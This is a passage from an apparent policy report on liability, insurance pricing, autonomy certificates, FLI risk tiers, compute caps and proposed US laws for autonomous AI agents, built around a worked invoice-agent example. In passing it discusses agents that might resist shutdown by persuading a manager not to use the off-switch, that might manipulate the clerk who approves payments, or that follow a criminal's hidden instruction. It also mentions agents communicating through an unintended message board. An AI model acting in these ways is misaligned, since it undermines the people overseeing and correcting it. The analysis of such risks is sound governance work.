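Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company, not just an AI system, to answer for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone always has a reason to prevent it. In their example, an agent buys an unwanted plane ticket to Japan, and the blame might fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the purchase. Baseline practices for each party would help avoid this, but the agent might still buy the ticket even if everyone followed them. The principle therefore also needs a rule for accidents where nobody is at fault.

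In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Under that law, the less control an employer or client has over the person acting for them, the less likely they are to be liable. Applied directly to AI, this rule would reward neglect, because a manufacturer could reduce its liability by moving its agent from Level 4 to Level 5. Kolt would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Relevant evidence would include who had seen the agent's safety tests and who could change its design.

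Kolt finds another rule of agency law more useful, which makes people liable for harm caused by their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising whoever acts for them. A similar rule could make the manufacturer liable for turning off a monitor, even though it never ordered a wrong payment. Agency law limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Removing it would protect victims of new kinds of failure, but companies would need insurance against accidents they could not have anticipated.

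The company best able to prevent a harm may not be able to pay for it. Suppose a software firm's faulty update makes all 300 of its customers' agents send a day's payments to the wrong accounts. At $800,000 each, the loss is $240 million, which could easily bankrupt the firm. Making the richer company that developed the model pay would compensate the customers but give the software firm less reason to test its updates. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the law instead held the software firm liable and required it to carry insurance, its customers would be compensated up to the policy's limit.

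### Proposals for compulsory insurance

The most radical proposals would make an agent a legal person that victims could sue, and require insurance for it. Victims would then not have to work out which company was at fault. Shavit and colleagues cite the legal scholars Lawrence Solum and David Vladeck for this idea. But Kolt notes that fines and prison would not deter an agent that doesn't value money or freedom, and that an agent designed to value its own money might put that money ahead of its user's interests. The pressure to prevent harm would therefore have to come from whoever pays the premium. Legal personhood could reduce that pressure if it protected the deployer from claims larger than the policy.

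Compulsory insurance doesn't require legal personhood. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that transact over a blockchain, considers requiring liability insurance for every agent, with premiums based on its reputation, safety certifications and past performance. The insurer would pay the victim, then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The paper recommends starting with full liability for the agent's creator or operator and moving gradually towards insurance and collateral posted by the agents. It lists tight operator control as a drawback of the first stage, although people worried about unsupervised agents would welcome that control.

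Other proposals link insurance to autonomy more directly. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that insurers charge more for systems with a high measured level of agency in sensitive fields unless they have safety mechanisms, and that regulators could set minimum coverage. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests using logs of people's interactions with an agent to set its premium, with surcharges for systems that let agents drift from their tasks without constraint.

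A regulator could set the minimum insurance cover at the largest loss an agent could cause before something stopped it. For the invoice agent, that would be $10,000 with a circuit breaker that trips after five payments to a new account, $60,000 with a manager who needs ten minutes to respond, and $800,000 if nobody checked until the next day. The minimum would rise as supervision became slower, but a deployer could lower it by installing a good automatic control. A minimum based only on the agent's level of autonomy would not give the deployer that incentive.

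*Insuring Every Action* (2026) goes further and prices each action before the agent takes it. The agent has a fixed reserve of money to cover possible losses, and every action it cannot undo uses some of it. For example, a payment to a familiar supplier might use $1 and a payment to a new account $200. Once the reserve ran out, the agent would have to leave further payments to a clerk. The reserve works like a daily spending limit, except that it limits the total risk of the payments instead of their total size.

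### A premium for the invoice agent

To price a policy, an insurer can start with the expected loss and add a loading, which covers its expenses, its profit and the cost of holding money for bad years. If *e* is the number of uncaught errors a day, *L* the average loss from each, *d* the number of working days and *k* the loading, the annual premium is

*P = e × L × d × (1 + k)*

The table assumes 250 working days, a loss of $2,000 per error with nothing recovered, and a 30% loading. It also assumes that the clerk correctly handles every error the monitor flags.

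| Share of the two daily errors caught | Uncaught errors a day | Expected annual loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| 80% | 0.4 | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| 95% | 0.1 | $50,000 | $65,000 |

Improving the monitor so that it catches 95% of errors instead of 80% would save $195,000 a year in premiums. A clerk who reviewed every payment would cost about $133,000 a year. If the manufacturer already had the 80% monitor, the clerk would have to catch just over half of the errors it missed to save more than she cost. The experiments on human approval suggest she might catch fewer than that.

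*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed formula. It multiplies the severity and probability of losses by the amount the agent is used, then adjusts for the system's design, its sector and the risk of many claims at once. An insurer would judge the design by how autonomous the agent is, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how much people oversee it. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections.

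The formula also divides the expected loss by one minus the profit margin instead of adding a loading. For an expected loss of $200,000, a 30% margin gives a premium of about $286,000, while a 30% loading gives $260,000. A buyer comparing quotes needs to know which percentage the insurer means.

The manufacturer probably should not insure its routine errors. With 0.4 uncaught errors a day, it would lose money about twice a week and pay $260,000 a year in premiums to get back around $200,000. Insurance makes more sense for rare, large losses. If an attacker has a 1% chance each year of redirecting a whole day's payments, the expected loss is $8,000 and the premium is $10,400. A policy could have a deductible of $10,000 per incident, so that the manufacturer would still pay for its routine errors itself and keep all the savings from a better monitor.

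### What insurers cover and exclude

Most existing insurance policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in such "silent" coverage, which insurers had not priced. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from demand for specialised cover.)

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American liability insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the broadest, and *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes the other two.

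| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies covering products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Their exclusions therefore apply equally to a chatbot that drafts advertisements and a Level 5 agent, and a deployer cannot avoid them by adding supervision. CG 35 08, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons expects disputes about how far such exclusions reach. If an engineer used a chatbot while designing a ladder that later broke, a court might have to decide whether a resulting injury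 arose out of AI.

Several large insurers have also filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

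These exclusions matter less for the invoice agent, because a wrong payment does not normally injure anyone or damage property. The manufacturer would be more likely to claim on its cyber policy. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. But most cyber policies are designed for security events, such as unauthorised access. A payment that follows a criminal's hidden instruction might qualify. If the agent misreads $1,300 as $13,000 and pays with its own valid credentials, some insurers may not consider it a cyber loss, because there is no attacker or unauthorised access. Giving an agent more authority can therefore make its mistakes harder to insure under these policies.

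Specialist insurance is available but limited. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover specific problems such as poor performance or false outputs, according to Claims Journal. Trout and colleagues report that standalone policies have limits of up to $50 million and are expensive and often narrow. Some companies combine insurance with control of the agent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent in February 2026, and argues that whoever can best observe an agent can price its risk most accurately and intervene to reduce it. The startup Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), but these plans don't show that it will pay claims.

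### Thin loss data

An insurer could estimate the invoice agent's routine error rate fairly quickly. Over 20 working days, an agent with 0.1 uncaught errors a day makes two on average, while one with 0.4 makes eight, though the insurer may have to wait for suppliers to complain before it can count them. Rare losses are much harder to price, because a company with a 1% annual risk of losing a day's payments would have one such loss per century on average, and its agent will change many times before then.

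Trout and colleagues therefore suggest supplementing claims data with tests. Realistic trials can estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks can show how much damage a failure could cause. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases prices on an agent's observed behaviour, where a company uses it and what the company's customers could lose. These methods measure the current agent instead of an older one. But a simulated attack shows only whether an attack can succeed, not how often criminals will attempt it.

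Insurers have priced the risks of new technologies with little data before. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear insurers, whose estimates were very accurate by the 1970s, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants. Agents change much faster than reactors, so an inspection of an agent would go out of date sooner.

Insurers could also pool their claims data. American malpractice insurers and anaesthesiologists pooled theirs to develop safer practices. By the 1990s the patient death rate had fallen to about a tenth of its 1970s level, though pooling was only one cause. An insurer with better data than its competitors has little reason to share it, so Trout and colleagues want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents.

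### Failures that affect many agents at once

Insurance works best when few customers have losses in the same year. Insurance for agents may not meet this condition, because three companies provide the models behind over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Shavit and colleagues add that models trained on similar data can share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on others.

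Suppose one insurer covers all 300 of the software firm's customers against the loss of a day's payments. The table compares separate attacks on individual customers with a shared fault that affects all of them. The bad-year figure is the amount that annual losses would exceed less than once in 200 years, a common standard for how much capital insurers must hold.

| | Separate attacks | One shared fault |
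|---|---|---|
| Annual chance | 1% for each customer | 1% for all 300 together |
| Average annual loss | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Premiums with a 30% loading | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Loss in a bad year | $6.4 million | $240 million |

The average loss is the same in both cases, but one shared fault would cost the insurer about 77 years of premiums. The insurer would have to hold far more capital, and a 30% loading would probably not cover the cost of holding it.

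Insurers currently manage this risk by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. The exclusion leaves the manufacturer without cover for a failure it can do little to prevent. It is also hard to apply without detailed logs. To check whether the model caused a misread bill, an investigator might have to run the bill through the model without the software firm's code and see whether the same error occurs. Using models from several companies would reduce the shared risk, but switching to a backup helps only after someone notices that the first model is failing.

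### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Requiring every deployer to insure against the larger losses would effectively ban deployment, because few if any insurers would sell the policies.

One proposal is to share the cost of AI disasters among companies and the government. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses above that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, including a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers. Its members would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason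 to check the others' safety. A mutual insurer suits a few large developers better than thousands of small deployers, who could not easily inspect one another.

Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, and investors would still need a credible estimate of the risk.

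A public backstop could prevent insurers from suddenly withdrawing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted construction projects and grounded flights until the government intervened. But a backstop can also encourage companies to take risks at taxpayers' expense. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened under the American terrorism programme, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. A government could charge AI companies for the protection and set safety conditions.

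No payment can compensate for a catastrophe that nobody survives. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes larger punitive damages after near misses, so that developers would pay for the catastrophe they risked.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when an insurer will bear the cost. Suppose the manufacturer buys full cover for $65,000, a price based on its monitor catching 95% of errors, then switches to a cheaper monitor that catches 80%. The insurer's expected loss rises by $150,000 a year, while the manufacturer saves money. A deductible would make the manufacturer share that loss, and regular checks would let the insurer raise the premium. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could supply the necessary data, such as how often an agent makes payments and whether humans check its work. This data would give insurers a detailed view of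 their customers' business.

There is mixed evidence on whether cyber insurers make their customers safer. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But insurers may have accepted businesses that were already safer, and many scholars doubt that cyber insurance reduces harm. Insurance may also attract criminals, because insured victims can afford larger ransoms.

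Linking premiums to autonomy levels would also give the manufacturer a reason to employ a clerk who approves everything, just to lower its premium. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers check how often people override the agent. A clerk with 48 reviews a day makes 12,000 decisions a year. If she refused none of them and also approved invoices planted to test her, the insurer should charge the Level 5 premium.

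## Licences, certificates and bans for the most autonomous agents

A licensing rule can prohibit a company from running an agent, or limit how it runs, until someone outside the company agrees, whereas a higher insurance premium still lets a dangerous agent run. Proposals of this kind range from a certificate for a single agent to an international ban on the largest models.

### Autonomy certificates

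The autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose is a digital document stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run. It covers one agent, with a particular model, instructions and tools, in one setting. Whoever builds the agent applies for the certificate, so the software firm would apply for the invoice agent's.

1. The firm sets up a working copy of the agent for the certifier to test. It also submits an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
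2. The certifier runs its own private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the autonomy case describes.
3. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. If it doesn't, the certifier asks for a changed agent, a better case or both.
4. When the agent's model, instructions, tools or setting change, the firm has to apply again. The certifier can work faster if the change is small and it approved the earlier version.

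An autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a stated context. It lists objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the conditions under which the case holds. One objective for the invoice agent at Level 4 might be that it never pays a bill above $4,000 without the clerk's approval. The firm could submit test results and the code of the payment tool that enforces this limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 large bills would again take 2,995 large bills without a failure. At 40 a day, this would take about 75 working days, so the certifier would probably use old or invented bills instead.

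Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help inspectors focus on long-term planning in Level 4 or 5 agents, and on when Level 2 or 3 agents decide to ask for help. They also expect certificates to help a company combining several agents avoid using only Level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions, or only Level 5 agents, which might hardly communicate. A Level 3 certificate could also support a safety case for high-stakes work, as evidence that the agent will consult someone before acting.

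However, a certificate shows how much an agent involves its user, not how well it does its job or how carefully the user responds. The software firm could hold a valid Level 4 certificate even if the manufacturer's clerk approved everything. To catch careless approval, a certifier could also plant bad invoices and require the customer's approvers to reject most of them.

Renewal may be the harder problem. If certification took six weeks and the firm changed the agent's instructions every month, the agent would never have a current certificate. Feng and colleagues don't define a minor update. A workable definition would cover changes that leave the payment limits and approval rules untouched, provided that separate software, which the model cannot alter, enforces them.

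Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, nonprofits or companies could issue the certificates. A company that depends on applicants' fees would have a reason to be lenient, so someone would have to check the certifiers too.

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute would give the decision to national authorities. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025) counts how many of three properties an AI system has to a high degree.

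- **Strong autonomy** means that the system can do tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it.
- **Strong generality** means a wide range of uses, including tasks the developer did not train the system for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, but a self-driving car doesn't.
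- **Strong intelligence** means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it, but GPT-4 doesn't.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One property | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks |
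| 2 | Two properties | Registration with a national authority | Authorities approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | All three properties | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations to train, or 10²⁰ a second to run | Ban until countries agree to lift the cap | The same ban |

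Every country where people can use the system has to approve its deployment, so a company selling an agent in 30 countries would need 30 approvals.

Autonomy alone puts a system only in Tier 1. It matters most for a system that is already general and expert, because adding autonomy moves that system from Tier 2 to Tier 3, which requires a formal proof instead of a risk assessment.

The institute compares Tier 2 to the rules for American nuclear plants, which it describes as requiring a study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Showing this from experience with 95% confidence would take about three million years of operation without a meltdown. Nuclear engineers instead estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of individual parts, such as pumps and valves. The invoice agent's deployer could make a similar calculation for the agent's payment limits and circuit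 breakers. This is harder to do for the model, because a single misunderstanding can cause many errors at once.

### Where a current agent falls

The newest system the institute classifies is OpenAI's o3, which it put in Tier 2 for generality and intelligence. Leading models have since become much more autonomous. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026. Used as a coding agent, such a model has all three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence), because it is at least as general and intelligent as o3 and METR has found that the newest models can finish tasks that take an expert about a week. It therefore belongs in Tier 3, and the institute's rule would keep it off the market until its developer produced a formal proof.

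The definition of strong autonomy depends on what a system can do, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels depend on how much its builders let it do. If a company made a person approve every action of its coding agent, the agent's level would fall, but it would stay in Tier 3. The institute's tiers therefore don't take a deployer's added supervision into account, but they also prevent a company from avoiding the rules by hiring an inattentive approver.

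An agent's tier also depends on what counts as the system. The invoice agent is strongly autonomous but does only one job, so by itself it would be in Tier 1, or Tier 2 if it matched expert clerks. The model inside it could do almost any office work, and with the right tools would be in Tier 3. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives similar tiers as his personal view, but also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could *easily make it* act alone. This fits language models better, because a user can turn one into an agent by adding a little software.

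### The compute cap

Tier 4 depends only on the computing power used in training, not on any of the three properties. Developers of leading models seldom publish this figure, so outsiders can't check every model against the cap, but they can estimate how long it would take to reach it. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would reach the cap of 10²⁷ operations in about 290 days, and a million chips would take 29 days. The largest AI companies can therefore plausibly exceed the cap, and some current models may already have done so. California's SB 53 applies from 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the cap.

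Whether a model is over the cap also depends on the method of counting operations. Aguirre would include the computing used to prepare the training data. If an earlier model wrote that data, the earlier model's training would count too, unless people had changed the data significantly. Suppose a company trains three models in succession, each with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the second and third each learn from text written by the one before. By the usual count the third model is well under the cap, but by Aguirre's it has used 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations and is illegal. The institute's own document doesn't specify a method.

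The cap on running a model is much looser for agents. If a model needs two trillion operations to produce a token and writes 100 tokens a second, each agent uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 500,000 agents would have to work together to reach the cap. At that rate, the 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a message board before the Hugging Face breach would have used about 0.2% of it.

Aguirre describes how governments could impose the cap. The United States would first ask companies to stop training runs above it, then require them within about a year to register any run above 10²⁵ operations. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 modern chips, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. An international agency would later take over, and could lower the cap if better algorithms made small models more dangerous. It would have to adjust the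 cap, because a fixed one would gradually allow more capable agents.

### Formal proof as a condition of release

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets an exact specification. The Future of Life Institute predicted in 2025 that AI would soon transform how such proofs are written, and AI has since advanced very quickly in mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* records that in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had found the proof with the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

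Much of the difficulty in proving a claim about an agent lies in stating the claim precisely. Riemann, by contrast, stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859, and it is still unproved.

| Requirement for the invoice agent | Can someone state it exactly? | What the proof must describe |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool rejects any unapproved payment above $4,000 | Yes | The payment tool |
| Revoking the agent's credentials stops new payments | Yes | The login system and the bank's software |
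| The agent pays only for goods that arrived | Partly | The warehouse, the supplier and the accuracy of their records |
| The agent never manipulates the clerk | No | Every message the agent could write and its effect on a person |

The first two requirements concern ordinary software, so engineers could prove them without proving anything about the model, as long as the model has no other way to make a payment. The third depends on facts outside any computer, so a proof could only show that the agent pays when the records indicate a delivery. A proof of the fourth would need an exact definition of manipulation, which nobody has.

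A proof can also rest on a false assumption. For example, a proof that OpenAI's agents could not communicate would have been worthless if it had left out the software system they used as a message board.

The institute's list of specifications includes cybersecurity, controllability and robustness to malicious use. Parts of the first two are provable in the same way as the payment limit. Robustness to malicious use is harder to prove because the same request can be innocent or criminal, depending on the user's intent. The institute also wants proof that a system will never resist being turned off. Engineers may be able to prove that a switch cuts an agent's access, but that would not rule out the agent persuading a manager not to use the switch.

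The institute suggests avoiding the problem by having AI write verifiable programs that do the work of a neural network. This could work for comparing an invoice with a purchase order, since both have known fields. It is less promising for reading a supplier's letter of complaint, because no one can specify the correct interpretation of every possible letter.

Aguirre's version of Tier 3 accepts a safety case that limits the risk of major harm, so a developer could use tests and engineering arguments where a proof is impossible. But he adds "alignment with human values" to the specifications, which is harder to define than anything on the institute's list. A more practical rule would require formal proofs for the software that limits and stops an agent, and a safety case for everything else.

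### Whether to ban full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue for a limit on autonomy that would apply regardless of any proof or licence. They rank systems by how much control people hand over, from those where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those where the model writes and runs new code by itself. They consider how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control.

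Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety, because an error can kill people. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues think systems that leave people some control can offer a better balance of risk and benefit, and they do not oppose all agents.

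One difficulty is deciding what the ban covers. Coding agents such as Claude Code already write and run code, often without asking, so a ban based on that ability would prohibit widely used products. If the definition of full autonomy also requires that nobody can intervene, a deployer could avoid the ban by adding an off-switch, which even Feng and colleagues' Level 5 includes.

The evidence on human approval also weakens the case for banning Level 5 agents, because a ban might only lead the manufacturer to employ a clerk who approves everything. The people who caught the false alarm in 1980 had a second source of information. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary has no such source, though telephoning the supplier would provide one.

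Full autonomy may also do more good than harm in some uses, such as the closed environments and very complex tasks that Feng and colleagues would allow for. In reply to a broader version of this point, the Future of Life Institute argues that "Tool AI", which people can control, could provide nearly all the benefits that companies promise from human-level AI, such as safer driving. But a driverless car gets some of its value from having no driver, and it is strongly autonomous by the institute's definition. The institute would allow the car because it isn't general, so the institute's position is narrower than that of Mitchell and colleagues.

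Another common objection is that a country with a ban would fall behind its rivals. The institute answers that an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it more than anyone else, so any lead would be short-lived. This is persuasive only to governments that believe the system would be uncontrollable, because a government that expected to stay in control would still see an advantage in going ahead.

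The case for a ban is strongest for particular actions that can do severe and permanent harm, where a person with independent information has a real chance of preventing that harm. Launching a weapon meets both conditions, unlike paying a $300 invoice.

### Permits already in use

Two American states have allowed autonomous systems to do work that normally requires a licensed person, but only for particular tasks or in particular places.

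In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, which involves less judgment than starting new ones.

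In Feng and colleagues' terms, the doctor begins as an approver and becomes closer to an observer after 100 patients. If the AI made no errors with those 100, the state could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 3%, or below 0.6% after 500 patients without an error. But a dangerous mistake that affected one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. Much of the protection therefore comes from the short list of treatments, which limits the harm from mistakes that the doctor's reviews miss.

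The numbers would not suit every agent. The invoice agent would finish its first 100 payments within an hour and reach its 500th on the second day, before any supplier had time to complain. A similar permit for payments should set a minimum period, a minimum number of payments, and an error rate at which approvals would resume.

California requires separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them for public use. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis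 crash far less than humans*.

In the same article, Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This average mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence about rare situations such as a closed freeway. It was therefore reasonable for California to restrict a system that was safer than human drivers overall, and the state did so before anyone was hurt.

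| Permission | What it covers | How supervision or permission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate (proposed) | One agent in one setting | The certificate lapses when the agent or its setting changes |
| Future of Life Institute, Tier 3 (proposed) | A whole AI system | Authorities certify a formal proof |
| Utah's pilot | New acne prescriptions from a short list | A doctor's checks become lighter after 100 and 500 patients |
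| California's driverless permits | Driving on approved kinds of road | The state can withdraw one kind of road |

Both states permitted full autonomy for one kind of action and refused it for others. An authority could likewise withdraw the invoice agent's permission to pay new accounts but let it keep paying familiar suppliers. The states can enforce their limits more easily than a regulator of invoice agents could, because police can see a driverless car on a freeway and a pharmacist can question a prescription, whereas only the bank could notice an unlicensed agent making payments.

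### Federal proposals in the United States

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that members of Congress have put forward on the most advanced AI models. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Permission before release | What the government could block | Status in early December 2026 |
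|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | None | Models it finds dangerous | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval for every advanced model | Any advanced model without approval | Introduced on 3 December; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators against federal standards | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft; not law |

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, is the only full licensing scheme of the three. Independent organisations would assess the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

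Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill based developers' duties on their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), not on their agents' autonomy. However, its definition of catastrophic risk included cyberattacks and thefts that a model commits "without meaningful human oversight", if they could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

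If such a risk was imminent, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The power over internal use matters because the Hugging Face breach began in a company's own test.

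The advocacy group ARI objected that this version left developers to decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. It also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for independent checks would take years to develop. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in limiting autonomy. Its draft would let a federal centre require AI companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Errors in that research could affect every later model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,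 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The bills would lapse if they had not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

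Until Congress acts, the federal system relies mainly on companies' agreement. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary review of new models but gave the government no authority to approve or block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed a testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The government may have more influence in practice, since Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approvals would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

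On 3 December the administration and AI companies set deadlines under an accord that *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also set January deadlines for control standards and reviews by their boards.

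None of the three bills would require a licence for the invoice agent, because they regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. But if the government used one of them to block the model the agent runs on, the software firm would have to move 300 customers to another model, and any autonomy certificate would lapse on the day of the switch.

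## Testing whether the steps bind anyone

A company can be free to ignore a published scheme even if the scheme describes a sensible safeguard for every autonomy level. A step binds someone only if it has five parts.

- **A named duty-holder.** One identifiable company or person has to act. "Organisations should" is not enough when a developer, a deployer and a user share an agent.
- **An observable trigger.** An outsider can see whether the duty has begun.
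- **A specified action.** Two inspectors would agree on whether the duty-holder has done it.
- **Someone who checks.** A person other than the duty-holder looks at the evidence.
- **A consequence for failure.** The duty-holder loses money, a customer or permission to run the agent.

"Use enhanced monitoring for highly autonomous agents" doesn't specify when it applies, what the monitor must achieve, who tests it, or what happens if it fails. A binding version for a manufacturer's invoice agent might say that if the agent can pay any bill without approval, the manufacturer must run a monitor that catches at least 170 of the 200 errors its outside auditor plants each quarter. If the monitor fails, the bank refuses unapproved payments until it passes.

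Naming a company as responsible may still leave its staff unsure who has to act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code for general-purpose models divides responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the manufacturer, the board might oversee the risk, the finance director own it, the security team monitor it and the internal auditor provide assurance. The code also expects a company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

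### What the Oxford memo supports and corrects

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is a memo published in June 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It deals with the most advanced AI systems, but much of its reasoning applies to smaller agents. It calls for specifying each tier's required precautions in advance, so that a company commits to them before it knows how burdensome they will be. This supports the demand for an observable trigger and a specified action.

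However, they would use a different trigger, basing their tiers on expected harm (how likely a harm is and how severe it would be) rather than on what a system can do. At Level 5, the invoice agent loses about $1 million a year to routine errors without a monitor, and $200,000 with one that catches 80% of them. A trigger based on expected harm distinguishes these two cases, but one based on autonomy treats them alike.

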